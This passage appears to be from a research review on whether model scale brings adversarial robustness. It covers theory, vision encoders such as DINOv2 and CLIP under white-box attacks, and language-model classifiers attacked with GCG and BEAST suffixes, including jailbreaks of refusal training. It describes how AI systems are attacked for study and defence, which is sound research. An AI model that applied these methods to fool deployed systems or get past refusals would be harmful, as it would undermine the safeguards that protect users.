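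The proof works because the attack makes an input look like an ordinary input with the opposite label. A classifier that labels the attacked input correctly must therefore mislabel its ordinary lookalike. Most attacked inputs have a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones. The 5% of ordinary inputs whose strong feature is wrong look the same. These lookalikes are at most 19 times rarer than the attacked inputs, so a classifier can succeed under attack only by making errors on ordinary data.

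The proof doesn't depend on the amount of data or the size of the model, so even a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution would be vulnerable if it were optimized only for accuracy. But the theorem holds only if p is below 1, so that the robust evidence leaves some uncertainty that only the weak features can reduce. This condition is questionable for photographs, since people label them well and are hard to fool. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

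They add that networks might rely on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. In a variation on their example, suppose the strong feature is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses it alone is 99.9% accurate with or without an attack. The most accurate classifier, however, also uses the weak features. The strong feature contributes ln(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9 to the log-odds, while the weak features together typically contribute 2 × 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 18. This classifier scores 99.995% on ordinary inputs and about 3% under attack. A learner trained only for accuracy would therefore give up nearly all its robustness to gain less than a tenth of a percentage point.

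Adversarial training avoids this outcome in the artificial dataset. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for slightly different settings (η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975), ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives ordinary and robust accuracy of p. The example therefore counts against the idea that scale alone produces robustness, but not against the idea that scale combined with adversarial training does.

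Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255 raised a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. The drop in ordinary accuracy could reflect an unavoidable trade-off, or the network may have had too little data for a harder task.

### The need for more data

An adversarially trained network can correctly classify every attacked image in the CIFAR-10 training set but only 47% of attacked test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) took this as a sign that the network had enough capacity but too few examples.

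"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, even in a simple problem. Two classes form round clouds in d dimensions, centred on opposite points θ and −θ. The point θ lies at distance √d from the origin, so its typical coordinate is about 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4), so when d is large, the noise is much larger than a typical coordinate of θ. One labelled example is still enough to classify new points with at most 1% error.

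If an attacker can change each of an input's d coordinates by up to ε, about ε²√d training examples are enough for 1% error under attack. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning method does much better against the attack than guessing. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as much data as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and the logarithm. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388.

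The extra data reduces noise in the learned weights, as a worked example shows. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 6, and let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1. A simple learner multiplies each example by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights. After one example, each weight is a true value of ±1 plus noise of size 6. Across 10,000 coordinates the noise mostly cancels, and the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker can exploit the full size of every weight, including the noise, so with ε = 0.2 accuracy falls to about 50%. After 36 examples the noise in each weight shrinks to size 1, and accuracy is above 99.99% with or without the attack.

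In this setting, more data makes the learner robust even without adversarial training. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect robustness to arrive later than accuracy, but not to expect that it will never arrive.

The penalty also depends on the type of data. If every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer one undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Nearly all pixels in images of handwritten digits are black or white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed for robustness. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

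Much of the extra data may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into one part that measures ordinary accuracy and another that measures whether the model's answers stay the same under attack. The second part can be estimated from unlabelled images. The paper proves that with enough unlabelled images, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

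More training data does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. It also describes cases where more data makes adversarially trained models less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of arguments applies to any classifier, however it was trained. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever one draws the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier makes all its errors inside a cap around one pole. Even if the cap covers only 1% of the surface, its edge nearly reaches the equator, so most points are close to an error. Any other arrangement of the same amount of error leaves the average point at least as close to one. The law of robustness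 also relies on concentration of measure in high-dimensional data.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, use it to link accuracy to robustness. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

z/√d,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. With d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. To double the distance, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about 2 in a million.

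"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A gradient search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Yet a perfect classifier for the spheres exists, since it only has to measure the distance from the centre. A simpler network suited to the problem learned a perfect solution with unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that comes close to a perfect solution with a modest number of examples. The bound therefore makes robustness on the spheres about as hard as eliminating error, but not impossible.

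Images do not lie on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat them as points in a cube, with one dimension for each pixel value between 0 and 1. Consider any class to which a classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and pick a random image from that class. The classifier either mislabels the image already or would do so after a change of length at most ε, with a probability of at least

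1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

Length means straight-line distance, and U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the cube. If a class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.97% of its images. The cube for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels measures 388 between opposite corners.

Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be alike, so these images are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, and U can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee is also much weaker if the attacker is limited in how much each pixel can change, as in most tests.

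Shafahi and colleagues show that having more dimensions does not by itself make images easier to attack. Enlarging handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images (3,136 and 3,072), yet classifiers for CIFAR-10 are much easier to attack, even after adversarial training. They attribute much of the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how changes to an image are measured.

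*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function generates each image from k random numbers. If the image changes by at most L per unit of change in those numbers, and no class covers more than half of the images, then more than 80% of images lie within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. With L = 1 and the usual scaling, this distance is about 20% of the length of a typical image vector for k = 100, but only 2% for k = 10,000.

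Real networks are far from this limit. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that changes of up to 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. In their tests, changes of 0.02% fooled an ordinary network on that share of images, and changes of 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network could therefore become about 50 times more robust before reaching the limit. Gilmer and colleagues found a smaller gap for handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors covering 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

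A robustness bound that holds for any classifier also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that if people do resist small changes, natural images cannot be correctly described as a smooth function of many random numbers. Schmidt and colleagues object that an argument that treats people and networks alike cannot explain why people easily recognise images that fool networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the results for spheres as a warning about geometry, and as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

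### Superposition

Vulnerability may also come from the way networks store what they have learned. There is good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and its cost is interference. If aᵢ is the activation of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, then reading feature j gives

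aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i.

The second term is zero only if the other active features are at right angles to feature j or their contributions cancel out. Few features are active at once on ordinary inputs, which keeps interference manageable, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary inputs never contain.

For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions stores the evidence for five classes in directions 72° apart, and the network chooses the class with the highest reading along its direction. An input contains evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2, and 0.1 each for classes 3 and 5. The network chooses class 1, whose reading is 0.07 higher than that of class 2. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.2, the reading for class 2 becomes the highest by 0.04, although the input still contains the most evidence for class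 1. This happens because the direction for class 3 points partly the same way as the direction for class 2 and away from the direction for class 1, so evidence for class 3 raises the reading for class 2 and lowers the reading for class 1.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks for tasks like this, in which they could compute the correct answer after any change to the input. They worked out the most efficient attack from the overlaps between features and compared it with the attack that projected gradient descent found. The similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

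Shared patterns of overlap between features also explained why attacks transferred from one network to another. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the data had no such correlations.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. When the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have more than enough dimensions for ten classes and are still easy to attack, so overlap between the classes is unlikely to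 be the main cause of their vulnerability. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be the main cause, but Stevinson and colleagues leave that mostly to future work. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They also cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) as showing that interventions on superposition can control how vulnerable a network is.

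The main experiments tested only small networks, so it is conjecture that this cause of vulnerability persists in larger ones. Stevinson and colleagues are concerned because superposition is normal in widely used models. ResNet-18, an image network, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B, a language model, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from 4,096. The researchers suggest that vulnerability may be an inherent consequence of storing so much information efficiently.

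A larger network has more dimensions but probably also stores more features, so interference between features need not shrink. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension rose. If the same holds in large models, their robustness will depend on whether the number of features grows faster than the number of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge, however, that superposition may dominate only where capacity is limited. It is also unclear how much networks suppress interference with non-linear operations.

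## Image classifiers at increasing scale

Researchers have tested hundreds of image classifiers that were not trained to resist attack, to see whether progress alone makes them robust. Whether the better classifiers are harder to fool than the worse ones depends mostly on how hard the attacker searches for inputs that fool them.

### The smallest successful change

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) collected 283 publicly available networks from about a decade of computer vision research. They tested every network on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category, and looked for the smallest perturbation to each photograph that would change the network's answer. To find it, they ran a three-step gradient attack with a medium limit on the perturbation's size, then lowered the limit if the attack worked or raised it if the attack failed, and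 repeated this until the limit hardly changed. A network's perturbation tolerance is the straight-line distance between each photograph and its attacked version, averaged over all the photographs.

Tolerance rose with ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean identical rankings). The most accurate network, a large vision transformer called EVA, labelled 89.6% of ordinary photographs correctly. It was about as tolerant as adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and about 22 percentage points more accurate. Vision transformers as a group tolerated larger changes than convolutional networks, an older design that scans images for local patterns.

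This is good evidence that undefended networks have become somewhat harder to fool, but it does not show why. The study tracks capability rather than scale, and the networks differed in size, design, training data and training method at once.

Part of the trend may also come from the measurement. A three-step attack is weak, and it exaggerates the trend if it misses more of the smallest successful changes on the more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues therefore attacked 100 of the networks again on 100 photographs with a slower and more effective method. The two attacks ranked the networks similarly (rank correlation 0.71), so the weakness of the first attack probably does not explain the whole trend, though it could explain some of it.

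Image size also affects the straight-line distance between a photograph and its altered copy. EVA takes photographs of 336 by 336 pixels, where the same change to every pixel produces 1.5 times the distance it would at 224 by 224. The trend also appeared when the researchers measured the largest change to any single pixel, which does not grow with image size in this way.

Every attack succeeded on every photograph and every network, because the search could always move to a larger budget. Tolerance therefore measures the smallest change an attacker needs, and even a large rise in it can leave a network unable to resist attacks at the budgets that benchmarks use. For example, if the smallest successful change to a typical photograph grew from 0.2/255 to 1/255 per pixel, tolerance would rise fivefold, but an attack with a budget of 3/255 would still fool the network on nearly every photograph.

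### Which parts of the picture an attack changes

Linsley and colleagues also compared the attacks with ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people marked the parts of a photograph that help them recognise the object. People tend to mark an animal's face, a car's front and wheels, and an aeroplane's cockpit and wings. The researchers correlated each map with the attack on the same photograph. A high correlation means the attack changed mainly the parts people use.

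These scores fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.53. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy, scored 0.38. EVA scored −0.15, and attacks on it mostly altered the background.

The location of a change matters because an attack that has to redraw a monkey's face may also confuse people, in which case the picture is no longer an adversarial example. If a larger change affects only the leaves behind the monkey, people might notice the noise but would still see a monkey. The more accurate networks thus required larger changes, but ones that would not alter how people classify the picture. This counts somewhat against the hope that capable systems will become robust by coming to see as people do.

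A training method called the neural harmonizer tries to produce that way of seeing directly. It works out how sensitive a network's answer is to each pixel, which gives a map of what the network relies on, and it penalises differences between this map and the human one:

loss = ordinary classification loss + λ × mismatch between the network's map and the human map.

The weight λ sets how much the human maps count. The method compares the maps at several levels of blur, so they have to agree on broad regions as well as details. Nearly 200,000 ImageNet training images have human maps, and the network learns from the label alone on the rest.

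Linsley and colleagues trained 14 networks this way. Attacks on these networks matched the human maps more closely than attacks on any other network did. An attack might, for example, distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a lower tolerance than an adversarially trained one (14.7 versus 24.0), but it was 14 percentage points more accurate. So the method avoids much of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

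Attacks still succeed against harmonized networks, however, and none of these networks exceeded 79% accuracy, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a network like EVA. The method also relies on human judgments that ordinary training does not include. Its success suggests that relying on the features humans use improves robustness, but does not show that networks come to rely on those features as they scale.

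### Visible changes that nobody searched for

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often a fixed set of changes fooled 36 models. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The changes were of six kinds:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
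- semi-transparent circles laid over the photograph;
- semi-transparent patterns of polygons;
- a new background, either black or noisy, behind the original object;
- corruptions such as blur, noise and snow;
- paintings, sketches and embroideries of an object instead of photographs.

They averaged the attack success rates for the six kinds and fitted two formulas:

success rate (%) = 55.5 − 3.2 × log₁₀(training images)

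success rate (%) = 141.2 − 13.4 × log₁₀(parameters).

Ten times as much data therefore goes with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data. Among these 36 the correlation between the two was 0.59, so each formula partly measures the effect of the other factor. A joint fit gives

success rate (%) = 137.7 − 0.5 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.5 × log₁₀(parameters),

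in which ten times as much data is worth only half a point.

That figure may understate the value of data. Four of the models were versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, and all four had the same number of parameters. Two were trained on images selected in the same way, 400 million for one and 2.5 billion for the other. Their success rates were 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, which is close to the first formula. But a third, trained on 2 billion images from different collections, had a success rate of 18.5%, so the choice of images mattered more than their number.

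DINOv2-G had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. It is the largest of the original DINOv2 encoders, which were trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that a small added classifier, or any other program, can use. The joint formula predicts about 20% for DINOv2-G, twice the actual figure. It predicts about 14% for PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images and the largest in the study, but the circles fooled PaliGemma on 67% of images and the polygons on 51%. Attack success rates tend to fall as model size increases, but they vary widely among models of similar size.

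Zimmerli and colleagues also showed the most damaging polygon pattern to six people, who had to choose among ten easily distinguished classes. Each person saw 25 images at each level of opacity. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| | No pattern | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
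| ResNet-50 trained on such patterns | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |

Human accuracy stayed above 93% throughout, so the patterns did not hide the objects. DINOv2-B, an undefended model with 87 million parameters, was about as accurate as the human participants until the pattern became heavy. The comparison did not include the much larger DINOv2-G. With six participants, differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

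Training on patterned images made ResNet-50 almost as robust as DINOv2-B. This robustness carried over to patterns with other shapes, but much less to colours absent from the training images.

Despite the study's title, these results provide little evidence about attackers who search for inputs that fool a model. The study tested every model on the same masks and corruptions, which is closer to the average case than to the worst case. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that their trends still need to be tested on gradient-based attacks. Average-case robustness has continued to improve. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a successor with 7 billion parameters scored best among the models compared on blur, noise and similar corruptions.

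### The same models under white-box attack

White-box attacks on the DINOv2 family gave very different results. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) attacked the family's four sizes on ImageNet with 30 steps of projected gradient descent. No pixel could change by more than 8/255, and the typical change had to stay within about 1% of the brightness range. The table compares the attack success rates, in per cent, with those for the circles and polygons.

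| Model | Parameters | Circles | Polygons | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 60.2 | 39.7 | 100 |
| DINOv2-B | 87 million | 41.9 | 21.9 | 100 |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 21.2 | 10.9 | 99.6 |
| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 13.4 | 8.1 | 99.6 |

A fiftyfold increase in model size made the circles far less effective but made almost no difference to the gradient attack, which cut DINOv2-G's accuracy from 85.2% to 0.3%. A version with a few extra learned inputs, called register tokens, did best, at 0.9%. All four sizes learned from the same images, so this is an unusually clean test of size, and it is evidence against the idea that size alone is enough for robustness.

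A much smaller change to the image can be just as effective. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) limited the change to 3/255 and lowered DINOv2-S's accuracy on another set of photographs from 94.9% to 0.0%.

An attacker does not need to know what an encoder is used for. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original direction, which disrupted every program that used the output. CLIP's accuracy at choosing the correct caption from 1,000 fell from 56.0% to 0.03%. DINOv2-S's score for finding pictures of the same building fell from 82.1 to 0.6, while the larger DINOv2-G's fell from 85.2 to 7.4, which is weak evidence that size helps.

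In the same study, average-case tests predicted worst-case accuracy poorly. DINOv2-S correctly classified 96.3% of unaltered photographs, 94.5% after blurring, 95.8% after heavy compression and none after an attack on the classifier.

SigLIP, a more recent encoder that also learns from captions, is the image encoder in PaliGemma. Attacks on SigLIP alone lowered PaliGemma's accuracy on open-ended questions about images from 77% to 42%, and on yes-or-no questions from 96% to 76%. Belousov and colleagues lowered these scores to 33% and 71% with a method designed to survive processing of the image. Neither attack used PaliGemma's language model, so a full white-box attack might do more damage. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked a similar system through both its CLIP encoder and its language model, reducing its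 performance almost to zero.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, reports greater robustness. White-box attacks on a detector built on DINOv2 never succeeded more than 62% of the time. The paper attributes this to DINOv2's training method and register tokens. But the encoders that kept less than 1% of their accuracy in the ImageNet test were trained the same way, and half of them had register tokens, so the encoder alone cannot explain the difference. It may come from the detector's task, which has only two possible answers, or from the strength of the attack.

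The near-zero scores were measured against an attacker who knows the whole system, which is realistic for encoders whose weights anyone can download. Attacks often fail when the attacker knows less. Pulfer and colleagues found that few attacks transferred from one encoder to another. After they retrained all of DINOv2's parameters for a new task, its accuracy was still 92% under attacks built on the public version. In Belousov and colleagues' tests, blurring each picture before classification raised DINOv2-S's accuracy under attack from 0% to 89%, as long as the attacker had not allowed for the blur.

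*Robustness Tokens* also depends on secrecy. It adds ten learned inputs to the encoder, which the defender keeps private, and the attacker builds the attack on the encoder without them. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 32% for DINOv2-S and from 0.3% to 63% for DINOv2-G. Larger models gained more, but the gains are in robustness to an attack transferred from the undefended encoder. An attacker who obtained the ten inputs could search for attacks on the complete system.

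### Scaling adversarial training

Adversarial training gives scale more to work with. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much more by training hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million synthetic ones at a time. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on different numbers of these images. They then attacked the networks with 40 steps at a budget of 8/255 and fitted the loss L, which combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, with

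L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the cost of having a small network, and the second is the cost of having few images. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Poorer images raise E, and the formula adjusts for this with a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. A straight line converts loss into accuracy:

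robust accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × L.

The researchers used the fit to choose the sizes of further networks. The best had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. Applying the formula to this network, and to larger ones, gives the following predictions:

| | Loss from network size | Loss from number of images | Remaining loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
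| The best network | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 74% |
| Ten times the parameters and images | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 78% |
| Unlimited parameters and images | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited parameters and perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The actual network scored 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on ordinary images. The network in the second row would take a hundred times as much computation and gain about four points. Most of the loss is already beyond what a larger network or more images can remove. Better images could remove some of it, which is why the last two rows differ.

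In 2024, the score of 73.7% was a record on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. The previous best was 71.1%, and Mądry and colleagues' best network had scored 45.8% under a weaker attack in 2017. Only part of the latest gain came from extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation as an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters. The smaller network scored 71.6%, about a point higher. Earlier teams had made their networks too large for the amount of data, as one might expect if Schmidt and colleagues are right that robustness requires more examples than accuracy does.

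Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to reach human performance, even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This forecast extends so far beyond the data that it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The slow progress it is based on is better established, since the formula behind the forecast also predicted the results of training on two sets of synthetic images that were not used to fit it. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, a smaller study by Debenedetti and colleagues, likewise found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

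### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

The predicted ceiling of 90% could reflect a limit of the networks or a fault in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own research group the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. They also gave the images to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can classify images. The three people then classified the original versions, and their average score was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images.

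If people could correctly label all of the other 7,371 attacked images, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the ceiling the formula predicts for networks. About a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their labeled class.

Participants can label a ruined image correctly by luck or mislabel a recognisable one through carelessness, so the researchers also counted invalid images by a stricter rule. An image was valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had created a convincing picture of something else, so the network and most participants gave the same wrong label. The others were too unclear to recognise.

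| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| People (estimate) | 90.5% | 96.5% |

Invalid images account for about 28% of the network's errors. The network also failed on 1,902 valid images, most of which people could recognise. The gap between the network and people therefore stays at about 17 percentage points when the invalid images are left out.

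The correction matters more for the ceiling. If nobody can correctly label a tenth of the images, a network that levels off at 90% has not fallen short of human vision. The case against relying on scale with adversarial training then rests on how much compute it would take to reach that level. The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network's figure comes from a long extrapolation and the human figure from three people who all worked on the project. The images were also designed to fool the network, and people might score lower on images designed to fool them.

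Invalid images may also be a problem in training. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack used for training turned a horse into something that could pass for a dog. Adversarial training would still reward the network for calling it a horse.

An attacker can fool EVA, a large undefended network, by altering the background of a picture, but to fool a network with strong adversarial training, the attacker often has to change what the picture appears to show. A budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do this on CIFAR-10, whose images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. To ensure that every altered image still shows its original class, the budget would have to vary by image instead of being a single limit per pixel.

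### Adversarial training on web-scale data

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so results on it provide little evidence about generality. On ImageNet, which has a thousand, earlier work cited by Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger networks with adversarial training generally keep more of their accuracy under AutoAttack.

AdvXL trains image encoders in two stages. It first trains them to match images from the web with their captions, as CLIP does, while an attacker perturbs the images. It then trains them adversarially on ImageNet.

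Malik and colleagues tested whether the resulting robustness extends beyond ImageNet. They fitted a simple linear map from the output of each of several adversarially trained encoders to CLIP's, so that the encoders could classify images by caption on datasets they weren't specifically trained on. Under a ten-step attack with a budget of 1/255, the two AdvXL encoders performed well across these datasets, while encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse.

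The researchers then put the AdvXL encoders into LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Most earlier defences adjust CLIP for robustness but keep its output close to the original, so that developers can swap the adjusted version into an existing system. Under strong attacks, LLaVA's accuracy on questions was an average of 11.7 percentage points higher with the AdvXL encoders than with these earlier defences.

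Malik and colleagues attribute the advantage to adversarial training on images and text together rather than to scale alone. Their comparison with the encoders trained only on ImageNet cannot fully separate the two effects, because the AdvXL encoders were also larger and had trained on far more images. Either explanation supports the view that scale helps when developers combine it with adversarial training.

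The timing of that training also seems to matter. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA model built on ordinary CLIP, the model did worse on both clean and attacked images. When they started from a robust encoder, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under attack by a further 4.3 points.

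## Language models at increasing scale

Size alone did almost nothing to protect image encoders from a strong white-box attack. The evidence on language models is more mixed. Larger models are harder to fool on some tasks but not others, and some attacks work better on them because the models are more capable.

### Why classification is a cleaner test

The best-known attacks on language models are jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. How a model's size affects its resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about whether a jailbreak has worked. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into saying harmful things. Other people then rated the success of 1,000 of these attempts on a five-point scale.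 Agreement between the raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was only 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

Refusal training also makes it hard to separate the effect of a chatbot's size from the effect of its training. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a larger chatbot may have learned to do this better. A small chatbot may resist a jailbreak only because it doesn't know enough to give a harmful answer.

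Classifying text avoids these problems. An email advertising life insurance is still spam if someone adds ten meaningless words to the end, so the correct answer is clear. Howe and colleagues therefore turned language models that had no refusal training into classifiers, in a study published in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels, and trained the result on 20,000 examples.

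### Models with no defence

The study used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is well suited to isolating the effect of size, because every model in the family learned from the same 300 billion tokens of text by the same procedure. There were six classification tasks:

- whether an email is spam;
- whether a film review is positive;
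- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful;
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless;
- whether two passwords match;
- which of two words is longer.

Qwen2.5 was tested on only the first four tasks and on a seventh, a text-generation task in which the chatbot versions of the models had to refuse harmful requests.

Every attack added meaningless text to the input. The main one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is a white-box attack that improves this text step by step, using gradients to choose which tokens to replace. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds the text one token at a time, and a baseline attack tries random tokens.

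On the film review task, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word length task, model size made no difference to the attack's success rate.

Skill at the task does not explain the pattern. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, accuracy without an attack rose by similar amounts on film reviews (86% to 96%) and word length (88% to 96%), but robustness improved on only one of the two tasks.

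Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, no more robust on spam, and not clearly more robust on helpfulness. Robustness also varied less with size than it did for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that one reason is Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of which larger models had generated.

Robustness improved steadily with size only on the refusal task, which was also the only task where the models had already had safety training. Before any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 chatbot refused 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to the safety training, since larger models learn more from each training example. Someone who tested only chatbots might therefore have concluded that size itself brings robustness.

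Chance also has a large effect on robustness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, compared Pythia classifiers built from different points in the last 3% of pretraining, and others that differed only in the random seed. These differences sometimes affected robustness more than a doubling of size, and occasionally more than a tenfold increase. The researchers' explanation is that training can end in many solutions that are about equally accurate on ordinary inputs, and only some of these are robust. Pythia's developers had pretrained each size only once, so part of any difference between two sizes may be due to chance.

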